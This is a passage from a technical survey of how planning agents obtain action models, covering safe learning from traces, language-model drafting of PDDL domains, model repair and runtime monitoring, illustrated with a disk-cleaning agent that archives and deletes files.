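This version treats archiving report.txt and archiving photo.jpg as unrelated actions. With ten files, the disk-cleaning agent has 20 actions and 24 true-or-false variables. If ε and δ are both set to 5 per cent, the number of traces comes to 18,657, and none of them would help the agent learn the actions for an eleventh file.

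Juba and colleagues therefore developed a lifted version, which learns one general description of archive(f) from all the files together. It needs to identify which objects in a state correspond to which parameters of the action, and for this they add an assumption, that an action never takes the same object for two of its parameters. Preconditions and effects may also concern only the objects the action names. The number of traces becomes

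m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

N is the number of ways to fill a predicate's places with an action's parameters, summed over every pair of a predicate and an action. The disk-cleaning agent has six predicates and two actions, with one way for each pair, so N is 12 however many files there are.

| Files | Traces, separate actions | Traces, lifted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 684 | 588 |
| 10 | 18,657 | 588 |
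| 100 | about 1.2 million | 588 |

The lifted bound follows from a counting argument. Each of the N possible facts can appear in a model's preconditions as true, as false or not at all, and likewise in its effects, so there are at most 3^(2N) models. If a model is too restrictive for more than a fraction ε of the traces, any one of those traces is enough to rule it out. The chance that m traces include none of them is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Multiplying e^(−εm) by the number of models bounds the chance that any such model survives, and setting the product equal to δ gives the formula.

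In practice a few traces can be enough. For a small delivery domain with three actions (drive, load and unload), the formula gives 324 traces, but Juba and colleagues show three short ones from which the algorithm recovers the real model. In tests on twelve domains from planning competitions, the algorithm needed one trace in eleven domains and two in the twelfth, though a single trace could contain dozens of actions. The conditions were favourable because a planner using the true model generated the traces in simulation, every state was fully visible, and the researchers chose only domains in which their assumption about parameters holds.

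An engineer who is unsure which facts matter could record a hundred more about the computer, such as whether the printer is on. Under the lifted bound, N would rise from 12 to 212 and the number of traces to 9,377. That is many more traces, but the number grows only in proportion to the vocabulary, and the larger vocabulary gives some protection against omitting a predicate that matters. Each extra predicate must vary in the traces, because one that never varies stays in the model, as "night" did.

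The assurance that the agent can solve new problems holds only if they resemble the old ones. An agent trained on night traces may fail to solve daytime problems, although it will still not produce a bad plan for them. This is a weakness compared with the hand-written models of NASA's Remote Agent, which covered stuck valves even though nobody expected them during the flight. A model learned from uneventful flights would forbid every action as soon as a valve stuck, if its vocabulary could express that the valve was stuck. Doing nothing may be the worst choice when a spacecraft is drifting out of its intended attitude.

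### What each extension assumes and costs

Most of the later work relaxes one of the assumptions. Juba and colleagues extend their algorithm to actions that take the same object twice. For example, suppose a command merges two files, and in the only trace the operator merges a file with itself, after which the file is locked. The trace does not show whether merging locks the first file, the second or both. The extended algorithm allows merging only where the answer makes no difference, as when the two files are the same or both are already locked. To express this in PDDL, it splits the action into variants, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous effects.

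Actions can depend on numbers, such as a tape's free space or a file's size. N-SAM, by Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities joined by "and", that effects are linear formulas, and that the arithmetic is exact. It treats each successful execution as a point and allows the action anywhere inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. This is safe because the linear inequalities define a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points.

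Suppose the operator has archived a 2 GB file with 10 GB free on the tape, a 6 GB file with 8 GB free and a 4 GB file with 30 GB free. The hull of these three points is a triangle. The agent may archive a 4 GB file with 12 GB free, but not with 35 GB free, because that point lies outside the triangle.

With n numeric variables, N-SAM needs at least n + 1 suitably independent observations of an action before it allows that action. A refinement, N-SAM\*, allows an action after a single observation by working in fewer dimensions, and Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe method can allow more from the same traces. Both algorithms' running time grows exponentially with the number of numeric variables an action involves. The convex hull software they used handled at most eight dimensions, so in two domains they had to tell the algorithms which terms were relevant.

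Mordoch and colleagues also use older results about learning from positive examples alone to show that no safe algorithm can learn preconditions that compare two variables, such as x ≤ y. The natural precondition for archiving, that the file be no larger than the free space, has this form. The hull remains safe, but no number of traces guarantees that it will cover nearly all the cases that arise.

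The experiments measured the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In a warehouse domain, the safe models allowed actions in at most 36 per cent of the test states where those actions would have worked. PlanMiner, a learner without a safety guarantee, reached 100 per cent after two traces. In a farming domain, though, only 57 per cent of the actions that PlanMiner's model allowed were possible.

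**Conditional effects.** Some actions have different effects in different circumstances. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) assumes complete and error-free traces, at most one triggering condition for each result of an action, and a known limit n on the number of literals in that condition. The number of traces required by the paper's bound grows exponentially with n. For the disk-cleaning agent with one file, and ε and δ at 5 per cent as before, the bound requires about 11,000 traces when n is 1, 89,000 when n is 2 and 428,000 when n is 3.

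They also prove that every safe learner faces this kind of growth in some domains. In their construction, each state has a random combination of n flags switched on, and the actions have no conditional effects. But any combination that has not yet appeared in the traces might trigger an unwanted effect, so a safe learner must forbid the action there until it has seen the combination. It therefore needs traces to rule out side effects that do not exist. Knowing in advance that n is small is very useful for this reason, and a person has to supply that knowledge.

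Traces often show only part of each state, so Le and colleagues apply the rules only to a literal whose value is visible both before and after an action. A literal that was false before the action cannot be a precondition, but if its value afterwards is hidden, it might still be an effect. Dropping it from the preconditions would then allow the action in states where the model cannot predict the result.

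The visible values must be correct. The sample bound also assumes that whenever an action succeeds while some literal is false, the traces show that literal's value both before and after the action with probability at least η. The number of traces needed is then the earlier number divided by η. If each value is visible half the time, independently of the others, η is a quarter, and the disk-cleaning agent needs 2,349 traces instead of 588. A second algorithm uses more of the evidence. For example, if a literal changes over two successive actions and the state between them is hidden, the algorithm records that at least one of the actions caused the change. Ordinary action models cannot express this, so the algorithm passes this information to a conformant planner, which searches for a plan that works whichever possibility is true. That search is generally harder.

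When effects are random, rule 2 fails, because an effect that did not occur this time may occur the next. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, instead learn a range for the probability of each effect, assuming that an action's effects occur independently of each other. Preconditions are handled as before. If an effect has not occurred in k executions where it could have, its probability lies between 0 and ln(1/δ′)/k, where δ′ is the permitted chance of error for that one range. To keep the chance of any error in the whole model below 5 per cent, the disk-cleaning agent with one file needs a δ′ of about 0.002. After a hundred runs of archive in which the command does not erase the original from the disk, the learned upper limit on the probability of that erasure is still about 6 per cent. Lowering the limit to one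 in a thousand takes some 6,200 such runs.

These ranges are meant for outcomes that are actually random. If the archive command fails whenever the tape is full, but the vocabulary has no term for a full tape, the failures in the traces only look random. The learned range then reflects how often the tape was full during recording, and does not predict what the command will do when the tape is full now.

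**Several agents.** Rule 3 attributes each change to the one action taken between two states. If a colleague's backup program runs at the same time as the agent's archive command and a file appears on the tape, the trace does not show which one put it there. A safe learner could record that at least one of them did, much as Le and colleagues do for successive actions. Until another trace distinguished their effects, a planner could rely on the file appearing only when both programs ran together. The agents would also have to coordinate when they act, since a correct model of one agent's actions does not prevent another agent from undoing its work halfway through a plan.

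### Two senses of "safe"

In all of this work, a model is safe if its plans can be executed and reach their goals, whether or not the outcome harms anybody. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues acknowledge that the word has other meanings, for instance in reinforcement learning, where it often means keeping some measure of the state above a threshold. They defend their own use partly by arguing that a planner with a safe model can enforce the more familiar kind of safety. The argument is sound, because Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints apply to the states a plan passes through, and a safe model predicts those states exactly. A constraint that holds throughout a plan in the model therefore also holds in the world.

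But somebody has to supply the constraint. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and write that a safe action model would never permit the treatment for such patients. By their definition, this is true only while the reaction is missing from the learned effects. Once the model has learned the reaction from the record of a patient who had it, the model can allow the treatment and correctly predict both the cure and the reaction. A planner whose only goal is to cure the flu would then prescribe it.

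The same thing can happen with the delete action on the disk. If the operator in the traces only ever deleted files that were already on tape, on-tape(f) survives as a precondition of delete(f), and the agent accidentally learns to delete only files that are backed up. If the operator later deletes a scratch file without backing it up, Rule 1 correctly removes the precondition, since deletion works without a backup. From then on, unless somebody has written a dont-disturb constraint, deleting the only copy of a thesis to free disk space is a safe plan in the learning sense, meaning that it will execute and reach its goal.

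## The case for letting a language model draft the model

Hand-written and learned models both depend on somebody thinking of tape space. Given the sentence "this command copies a file to tape", a language model might supply both the predicate for tape space and the precondition that uses it before the agent acts. The conditions that engineers forget are often so obvious that nobody mentions them when giving instructions, but people do mention them in manuals and in complaints about failed backups, which language models learn from.

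The other half of the case is about search. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) argue that language models are better at describing what actions require and bring about than at putting them in order. They therefore had GPT-4 write a PDDL model and left the ordering to Fast Downward, a classical planner that returns only plans that are valid under the model it is given. On its own, GPT-4 found correct plans for 15 per cent of 27 household tasks and none of 21 delivery tasks. Using models that GPT-4 had drafted and people had corrected, Fast Downward solved 95 per cent of the household tasks and all of the delivery tasks.

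Sound search does not guarantee that the drafted model is correct. The work on drafted models offers no theorem comparable to the one for Safe Action Model learning, because nothing ensures that a language model's mistakes will only make the draft too restrictive. The case for drafting therefore depends on experiments and on how each one measured success.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the common-sense premise most directly in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*. They fine-tuned one language model to predict preconditions and another to predict effects, and human judges found that the output matched their own understanding of the world. This is encouraging, but the judges could easily have overlooked a missing condition they would have forgotten themselves.

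### Drafts with and without human correction

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 one action at a time, with a description of the domain and two worked examples from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks. The list of predicates started empty, and GPT-4 had to explain each new predicate in plain English. After the last action, they repeated the process with the full list, because a predicate introduced for one action can reveal a precondition of another. For instance, GPT-4 might not account for shut cupboards until it has described the action of opening one.

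GPT-4 wrote 41 actions across three domains, and graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in them. Three were syntax errors and 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, made more than 350 errors. All but six of GPT-4's errors were in the household domain, where a one-armed robot has 22 actions. The action for picking up an object lacked the condition that nothing is stacked on top of it, although the available predicates could express it. The action for slicing required the food to be on a cutting board and on a piece of furniture at the same time, which is physically impossible, so a planner could never use the action.

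People then described the 56 factual errors in English, and GPT-4 changed the PDDL accordingly. Correcting them all took 59 messages. Correcting a draft takes less writing than starting from nothing, and the person doing it does not need to know PDDL. But a missing precondition is no easier to see in a draft by GPT-4 than in one by a colleague, and the reviewers in this experiment were experts looking for errors.

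In another test, Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 only minimal descriptions of the household actions, so it had to propose most of the conditions itself. The resulting model had about 45 errors, under a looser standard that only required the preconditions and effects to connect the actions properly with one another. The result still supports the claim that GPT-4 can fill in much of what a description leaves out.

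In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with an automatic test. They took nine domains with known PDDL models, removed one action at a time and had a language model rewrite it from a one-line description and the list of allowed predicates. For two problems in each domain, they generated up to 100 plans with the original model and up to 100 with the altered one, then used a validator to check each set against the other model. If every plan passed, they counted the models as heuristically equivalent. Equivalent models always pass this test, but a faulty one can also pass if none of the sampled plans exposes the fault.

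They tested StarCoder and six versions of LLaMA, all far weaker than current models. The best, LLaMA-2-70b, wrote usable PDDL in 94 per cent of attempts, but only 25 per cent of attempts passed the equivalence test. In another 44 per cent, the planner found no plan. An agent with such an action model does nothing, and its owner soon notices. In 14 per cent, a plan that works in the original domain was invalid under the generated action model, and in 12 per cent, the generated action model led to a plan that fails in the original domain. These last errors are the most dangerous, because the planner returns a plan with no sign that anything is wrong.

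### LLM-DMGR, step by step

Oswald and colleagues needed a ready-made vocabulary, and Guan and colleagues needed people to correct the drafts. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, set out to do without either. Their system, LLM-DMGR, receives short descriptions of the actions and of one sample problem, along with each action's name and the types of its parameters. It then works in three stages:

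1. Knowledge extraction. A parser turns the descriptions into triples such as (robot, at, room), which suggest predicates. The system adds definitions from the dictionary WordNet and, for each verb, information from VerbNet about who or what takes part in the action.
2. Action-level repair. The language model writes the actions one by one and reuses earlier predicates where it can. A program checks the syntax, and a language model looks for inconsistencies. It might find, for example, that tile-clear and tile-free mean the same thing. This matters because an action that makes tile-clear true would not satisfy another action's precondition tile-free. Each action gets up to three attempts.
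3. Planner feedback. The system assembles the actions into a domain model, and the language model translates the sample problem into PDDL. Two classical planners try to solve it. If either succeeds, the system stops and returns the model. If both fail, two language-model agents each analyse one planner's output and debate what to change, and a third agent combines their suggestions into instructions for a new draft. The system goes through at most three such rounds.

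Planner feedback can reveal a precondition that nothing satisfies or a missing effect that the goal depends on, but not a missing precondition, because removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid. Suppose LLM-DMGR drafted the disk-cleaning agent's model and left out tape-has-space. The planners would immediately find a plan to archive the file and then delete it, and the system would return the faulty model. The checks on single actions mostly concern form and consistency, so they would probably not catch the omission either. Whether the model contains tape-has-space therefore depends almost entirely on whether the language model includes it unprompted.

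Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, with ten new problems in each, and averaged the results over three runs. The solving rate was 0.95 with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the language model and 0.93 with GPT-5-mini. They also measured coverage, the share of the true model's preconditions and effects that had an equivalent in the draft. A language model proposed the matches, and two of the researchers checked them.

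| Domain and language model | Problems solved | Preconditions covered | Effects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| All ten, GPT-5-mini | 93% | 99% | 97% |
| Movie, either model | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Grippers, GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Barman, GPT-5-mini | 33% | 93% | 92% |

The averages cover ten domains. The system solved every problem in nine of them, but in the tenth, Barman, it solved only 47 per cent with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 33 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Barman, which is about a robot that mixes drinks, has 109 preconditions and effects, far more than any other domain in the test. The five other methods that Liu and colleagues tried solved none of the Barman problems. GPT-5-mini's drafts for Barman lacked only 7 or 8 per cent of the true preconditions and effects, yet the system still failed to solve two thirds of the problems.

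The result for Movie is more worrying for safety. The drafts lacked 15 per cent of the true effects, yet the planner solved every problem. An agent with such a model would seem to work perfectly, but its dont-disturb constraints could not protect against the changes that the model leaves out. The solving rate cannot reveal this, because the paper's formula counts a problem as solved when the planner finds a plan using the draft, whether or not the plan would work in the true domain.

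Coverage measures only recall, the share of true conditions and effects that the draft contains, so inventing false ones does not lower a draft's score. A false precondition might merely stop the agent from acting, but a false effect could lead it to rely on a backup that does not exist.

The descriptions also made the system's task easier. A language model wrote them by translating the true PDDL models into English, and people checked the result. The descriptions covered how each action changes the state without listing its preconditions and effects, so 98 per cent coverage of preconditions is still impressive. But a text derived from a complete model is likely to mention the right objects and distinctions. Someone describing a new system from scratch might never mention that tapes fill up. The ten domains are also public, so the language models may have seen them in training.

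Comparisons with simpler methods show how much of the result comes from the language model itself. The two models reached solving rates of 0.53 and 0.71 with a single direct request, and 0.86 and 0.84 when asked to reason step by step, which is most of the way to the full system's results. When Liu and colleagues removed planner feedback from LLM-DMGR, the rate fell to 0.90 with both models, with most of the loss in the harder domains.

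### Why preconditions come out worse than effects

*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2026) compares three ways of drafting a domain, using human-written descriptions of about 100 domains. The language model writes the whole domain at once, one action at a time (as in the experiments by Oswald and colleagues), or each action's parameters, preconditions and effects separately. A parser reports errors, and the language model has up to three attempts to correct them. The table gives averages over nine language models. The last two columns show F1 scores after correction, out of 100. F1 combines recall with the share of the draft's conditions or effects that are correct.

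| Written in one step | Parses at first | Parses after correction | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | 32% | 87% | 57 | 61 |
| One action | 65% | 93% | 64 | 70 |
| One part of an action | 61% | 93% | 64 | 70 |

Nearly all the drafts parse after correction, but their content is much less reliable. Preconditions scored below effects for every language model and every drafting method. DeepSeek-R1 had the best precondition score, 70.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well overall. All nine language models date from 2025 or earlier.

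Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that text tends to state effects explicitly and leave preconditions implicit. The archive command's description fits this explanation. "Copies a file to tape" gives the effect, and few writers would add "provided there is room". If the explanation is right, a draft depends on the language model's common sense most for preconditions, and in these tests common sense filled in only part of what the text left out.

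The scores probably understate the quality of the drafts, because each draft is compared with a single reference model. A draft loses points for a redundant condition even if it does not affect which plans are valid. Liu and colleagues accepted equivalent conditions that were worded differently, and found that preconditions scored at least as well as effects. But they also used newer language models and better-known domains, and did not penalise invented conditions, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether language models have improved at drafting action models.

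Asking a language model to review the draft made it worse. Tantakoun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review actions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a checklist whose first item was whether any necessary preconditions were missing. The reviewer suggested changes to 81 per cent of the actions, and the precondition score fell from 66 to 55. Reviewers often proposed removing necessary predicates, despite instructions to look for unstated constraints. For a safe agent, this is a worse error than adding unnecessary ones. Checking the syntax after every action also lowered the scores, because the language model tended to fix syntax errors by simplifying the action.

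An engineer who worries more about missing preconditions than unnecessary ones could collect several drafts that use the same predicates and keep every precondition that appears in any of them. A necessary precondition would then be missing only if every draft omitted it. However, the agent would find fewer plans, and the gain could be small because drafts by one language model may well share omissions. None of these studies tested this approach.

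Language models do much better when the text states everything they have to formalize. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste supplied a trusted action model and asked language models only for the objects, initial state and goal of each problem. Two open models, Qwen 3.5 122B and GPT-OSS 120B, correctly formalized between 98 and 100 per cent of 2,550 problems. The descriptions followed templates that spelled out every fact, so the task needed little common sense.

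The strongest language models in any of this work are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) also tested on problem files, not action models. In most classical settings, nearly all their files passed the operational checks, such as whether a planner could solve the problem, but how closely they matched the benchmark's own files varied more. No study here had the strongest models of late 2026 draft an action model, so the published scores probably understate what such models can do. It is unknown whether the gap between preconditions and effects has closed.

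### Transition models written as program code

A language model can also write the transition model as an ordinary program, often called a code world model. One function returns the next state for a given state and action, and another lists the possible actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, says this has an advantage over asking a language model to predict each next state, because people can inspect the program, replay it and verify it separately from the language model that wrote it.

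Verification usually means comparing the program with recorded transitions. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) counts a program as correct if it reproduces every transition in a data set. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) use a similar test to repair programs. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five random games, and turned each recorded step into tests of whether the program predicted the same state, reward and legal moves. Gemini used the error message from each failed test to revise the program until every test passed or the budget ran out. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves.

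This produced correct programs for all five games in which players see everything, and accurate ones for four of the five with hidden information. The exception was gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. After 500 calls to Gemini, the gin rummy program still predicted fewer than 80 per cent of new test transitions correctly. In nine of the ten games, the agent that used the program to search for moves did at least as well as Gemini choosing moves directly.

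Unlike most traces, the game records list the legal moves at every step, so a program that allows an illegal move in a recorded state fails a test. A log of successful archive commands has no such list, and as Juba and colleagues pointed out, a model with no preconditions is consistent with every successful trace. Lehrach and colleagues' tests would therefore be much weaker evidence about preconditions for the disk-cleaning agent than for a board game.

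When there are no records, developers can check a program against general conditions. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it parses and runs in a sandbox without violating declared invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. A second language model can also criticise the program. They acknowledge that this shows the program respects the invariants, not that its rules are correct. When a language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, every program passed, but none had all its rules right. A program in which archiving always succeeds would also pass unless somebody had declared an invariant about the tape's capacity. Anyone who thought of that invariant would probably have thought of the precondition as well.

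Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured what a forgotten rule can cost. The experiment used a small chess-like game with an extra rule: if neither side has won after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. If a rule affects a random game with probability r, the chance that N recorded games all miss it is

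(1 − r)^N.

With 40 games this is 36 per cent, and it takes 180 games to reduce it to 1 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the extra rule. Nine passed every test, and in each case the recorded games happened not to involve the rule. A planner using these nine programs scored 34.5 per cent against one with the true rules, where equal players would score about 50.

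More examples did not repair the programs. Neither GPT-5.4 nor its smaller version inferred the missing rule, even with 54 recorded transitions that showed it at work and 12 rounds of revision. The programs did fail their tests, so a developer would have known something was wrong. When the description included the rule, the smaller model coded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules they are given into code but do not infer missing ones.

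This does not refute the argument from common sense, because the extra rule is an arbitrary convention that nobody could guess. A language model may well include the fact that a full tape has no room for another file, since that is general knowledge. But if the archive command also skips any file whose name is longer than 100 characters, that is a fact about one program, like an airline's rule about cancelling trips. A language model can include it only if the description or the records contain it, so someone still has to know about such rules and write them down.

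## The case for using a fallible model and checking it

An action model can lack a rule that nobody has noticed or recorded, whether the model is handwritten, learned or drafted. Some researchers conclude that no source of action models deserves full trust, and that developers should focus on finding a model's errors and limiting the damage. For example, NASA's Remote Agent team adopted flight rules instead of making some corrections to its model.

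### Repairing a model from good and bad plans

Suppose an engineer knows a plan that works in reality but is invalid according to the model. A repair program looks for the smallest set of changes to the model that makes the plan valid. Each change adds or removes one fact in an action's preconditions or effects. Without a preference for small repairs, the program could make almost any plan valid by deleting many preconditions. Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, found the smallest repair within a second for all but one of their flawed domains.

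Good plans can show that a model is over-restrictive, but not that it is over-permissive. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026) point out in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* that adding a precondition never helps make a plan valid, so a program that has only good plans does not try adding one. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, therefore also use bad plans, which are valid in the model but fail in reality. The user has to say which step fails.

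The program tries each plan and, for each one that gives the wrong result, collects the changes that could correct it. It then chooses the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from each collection, and repeats the process until every plan gives the right result.

After the disk-cleaning agent loses a file because the tape was full, its engineer can record archive(f), delete(f) as a bad plan that fails at archive(f), with the initial state {on-disk(f), drive-online}. The program must then give archive a precondition that is false in that state. With the original five predicates, any of five single changes would work. The program could require on-tape(f), tape-has-space or space-freed, or it could require that the file is not on disk or that the drive is not online. Only tape-has-space is correct. The engineer can rule out the other four by adding a good plan with the same two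 actions on a day when the tape had space, because those four preconditions would forbid it.

If the vocabulary had no predicate for tape space, both plans would start in the same state, and no repair could make archive(f) work in one and fail in the other. An engineer could infer that a predicate is missing, but the program would not report it, because it never halts when there is no repair.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 15 domains with random errors. It used both good and bad plans and corrected 44 per cent of the errors on average, while the 2023 method, which uses only good plans, corrected 26 per cent. They also removed preconditions by hand from three domains. The new method found every error in all three, but the old one found no repair in two, because every good plan was still valid. Even with the new method, a repaired model can give the right result for every test plan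 and still contain most of its original errors. Bad plans are also hard to obtain. They come from simulation or execution, and by the time the disk-cleaning agent has executed a bad plan, someone may already have lost a file.

### How hard repair is

In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher study how hard it is to make a given plan executable with at most k changes. A program that may only remove preconditions and delete effects can solve the problem in polynomial time. If it may also give actions new add effects, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed repair is quick to check but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. When an action occurs several times in a plan, one new effect can correct several later steps, and choosing the fewest effects that correct them all is a form of the set-covering problem.

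Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-complete when only bad plans are given, but their program repaired almost all the test domains within 100 seconds.

A list of plans cannot express a rule such as "never delete a file before archiving it", which applies to infinitely many plans. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) let the user write such rules in a temporal logic. They prove that repairing a model so that every valid plan obeys a rule is PSPACE-complete. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete, and most theorists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Many safety constraints apply to all plans, so a safe agent may need this harder kind of repair.

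Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, look for the fewest changes to a planning model that make a forbidden state unreachable. In one of their examples, an office workflow allows an application to be both escalated and approved. Their program may add preconditions, remove add effects or introduce delete effects, and they prove that such changes never increase the number of plans that reach the forbidden state. This suits a workflow, because the office can change its procedures to match the repaired model. A machine such as a tape drive would keep working as before, so if the program removed a real effect from its model, the forbidden state would be unreachable only in the model.

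### Repair with language models

The symbolic method ignores the names of actions and predicates, so it has no basis for making archiving depend on tape space rather than on space-freed. A language model can use the names. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, compared the two approaches on 12 domains with known errors. The F1 scores in the table measure how closely the proposed changes match the true repair.

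| Method | F1 score | Test plans with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic repair | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models came much closer to the true repair, but their repairs failed some of the tests. In one domain, GLM 5.2's repair passed only 6 per cent of the tests. A developer could combine the methods by having the symbolic program find several repairs that pass every test and a language model choose the most plausible one. This would probably pick tape-has-space from the five changes above, even without a good plan. It would help less with arbitrary rules, which are not apparent from the names.

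*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) treats repair as a search over feedback messages. A language model drafts a domain, and a validator tests the draft on plans known to work. Each plan that fails produces a message about the inapplicable action or the missed goal. The program sends each message to the language model separately and gets a different revised draft for each. It then continues from the most promising draft, judged by how many good plans it still rejects and how many revisions led to it. The search stops when a draft accepts all the good plans, or after 15 rounds.

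Other messages concern landmarks. A landmark here is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every working plan. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent could load a blank tape. If the tape in the drive were full, the agent would have to load a blank one before backing up a file, so loading a tape would be a landmark. A draft that omitted the precondition tape-has-space would produce plans that skip this step, and the missing landmark would reveal the error. Landmarks can therefore expose a missing precondition, which good plans cannot. But Oswald and colleagues computed the landmarks from the true model, which a developer would not have, and their search can stop before a draft satisfies every landmark.

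Each draft's score came from checking its plans against the true domain and the true domain's plans against the draft. With GPT-5-mini, the average score rose from 54 per cent without feedback to 71 per cent with search and both kinds of feedback message. Choosing messages at random gave 67 per cent, and did better than search in some domains. With search and both kinds of message, the program reached a perfect score at least once in each of the eight domains, but in only 34 of 160 runs. A developer without the true domain could not tell which runs had produced a perfect score.

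### Questioning an agent about its actions

Repair depends on plans whose results somebody already knows, but another method lets the developer choose which situations to ask about. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) learn the action model of a black-box agent, whose internal workings they cannot inspect, by asking it questions. Each question gives a starting state and a plan. The agent reports how many steps of the plan it could carry out and what state it would end in.

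The program keeps track of which models fit the answers so far. It picks a point on which they differ, such as whether drive-online is a precondition of archiving, and uses a planner to construct a question for which they predict different answers. The agent's answer rules out at least one possibility. If the vocabulary is adequate, the actions are deterministic and the answers are correct, the final model behaves the same way as the agent's.

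With six predicates and two actions, the disk-cleaning agent could have any of about 282 billion models, but six questions are enough to find the preconditions of archive(f). After one successful trace at night, Safe Action Model learning had kept six possible preconditions. A questioner can start from the state in that trace, reverse one of the six facts at a time, and ask whether archiving still works. It fails only when the reversed fact is a precondition, provided that silent failures are counted as failures. Learning from successful traces alone would rule out an irrelevant fact only if that fact happened to vary, and could never confirm that the rest were preconditions.

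The answers' value as evidence depends on how the agent produces them. If the disk-cleaning agent consults its own action model, it will answer that archiving works on a full tape, and the learned model will contain the same mistake. An auditor can still inspect the learned model and may notice that it omits tape space. To find out what actually happens, the developer would have to test the actions in a simulator or run the real archive command on a spare tape. A simulator is also a model, and its programmers may also have left out the limit on tape space.

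### Monitoring the agent as it acts

A runtime monitor compares each observed change with the change the model predicts. If they differ, the agent abandons its plan and does something safer. A monitor would have checked the tape for f after the disk-cleaning agent ran the archive command. Finding no copy there, it would have stopped the agent from deleting the original, even though the model was wrong.

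This works only if the monitor checks the right facts. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that checks the next action's preconditions after each step and the goal at the end. If a check fails or the agent cannot find a plan, it explores by reinforcement learning until it reaches a state from which it can plan. It can then add what it has learned to its model as a new action. In one puzzle, the agent learns to move a ball that is blocking a door.

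These checks would not save the disk-cleaning agent's file. The only precondition of delete(f) is on-disk(f), which still holds after the failed archive. After the deletion, the agent's goal, space-freed, also holds. The missing fact, on-tape(f), matters only to the dont-disturb constraint, so a safe agent's monitor has to check every fact its safety argument relies on. Exploring in response to a mismatch would also be dangerous when the agent can delete files.

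ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives monitors for systems in which a computer controls continuous physical motion, such as cars. The developer first formally proves that a model of the controller and its surroundings is safe. From that proof, ModelPlex derives a formula that is true of two successive sensor readings only if the model allows the change between them. It can also derive a check that tests each of the controller's decisions before it takes effect and allows for disturbances of limited size. If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, such as braking.

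As long as every check succeeds, the safety proof applies to what the system has actually done. This improves on a proof about the model alone because the system tests whether the proof still applies. The approach depends on accurate sensors and on a fallback that is safe even when the model is wrong. If a car's monitor detects a mismatch because the road is icy, for example, the brakes may not work as the model predicts either.

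Nathan Fulton and Platzer applied such monitors to agents that are still learning. In their 2018 work, while the agent's observations agree with the verified model, it may choose only actions that the model permits. After a mismatch it may try other actions, and it is rewarded for returning to situations that the model describes. The safety proof does not cover this period. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with several models and discards those that the observations contradict. The agent may take an action only if every remaining model counts it as safe. The guarantee depends on somebody having included a correct model in the initial set.

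### When the monitor is too late

The main objection to monitoring is that the monitor may detect an irreversible error only after the harm is done. The disk-cleaning agent was lucky because its archive command failed harmlessly and the dangerous action came afterwards. If the drive instead overwrites its oldest file when the tape is full, archive(f) succeeds and destroys another file in the same step. A monitor that checks the whole tape will detect the loss and stop the agent, which prevents further losses but not the first.

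The objection is therefore right about actions that do harm the first time the model is wrong about them. Developers can make such cases rarer by having the agent check the actual tape just before it deletes anything, or move files to a trash folder and empty it a week later. But to know which actions need these precautions, developers have to know which effects are irreversible, and the model may be wrong about that. For example, an engineer would certainly list delete as dangerous, but might well leave out archive.

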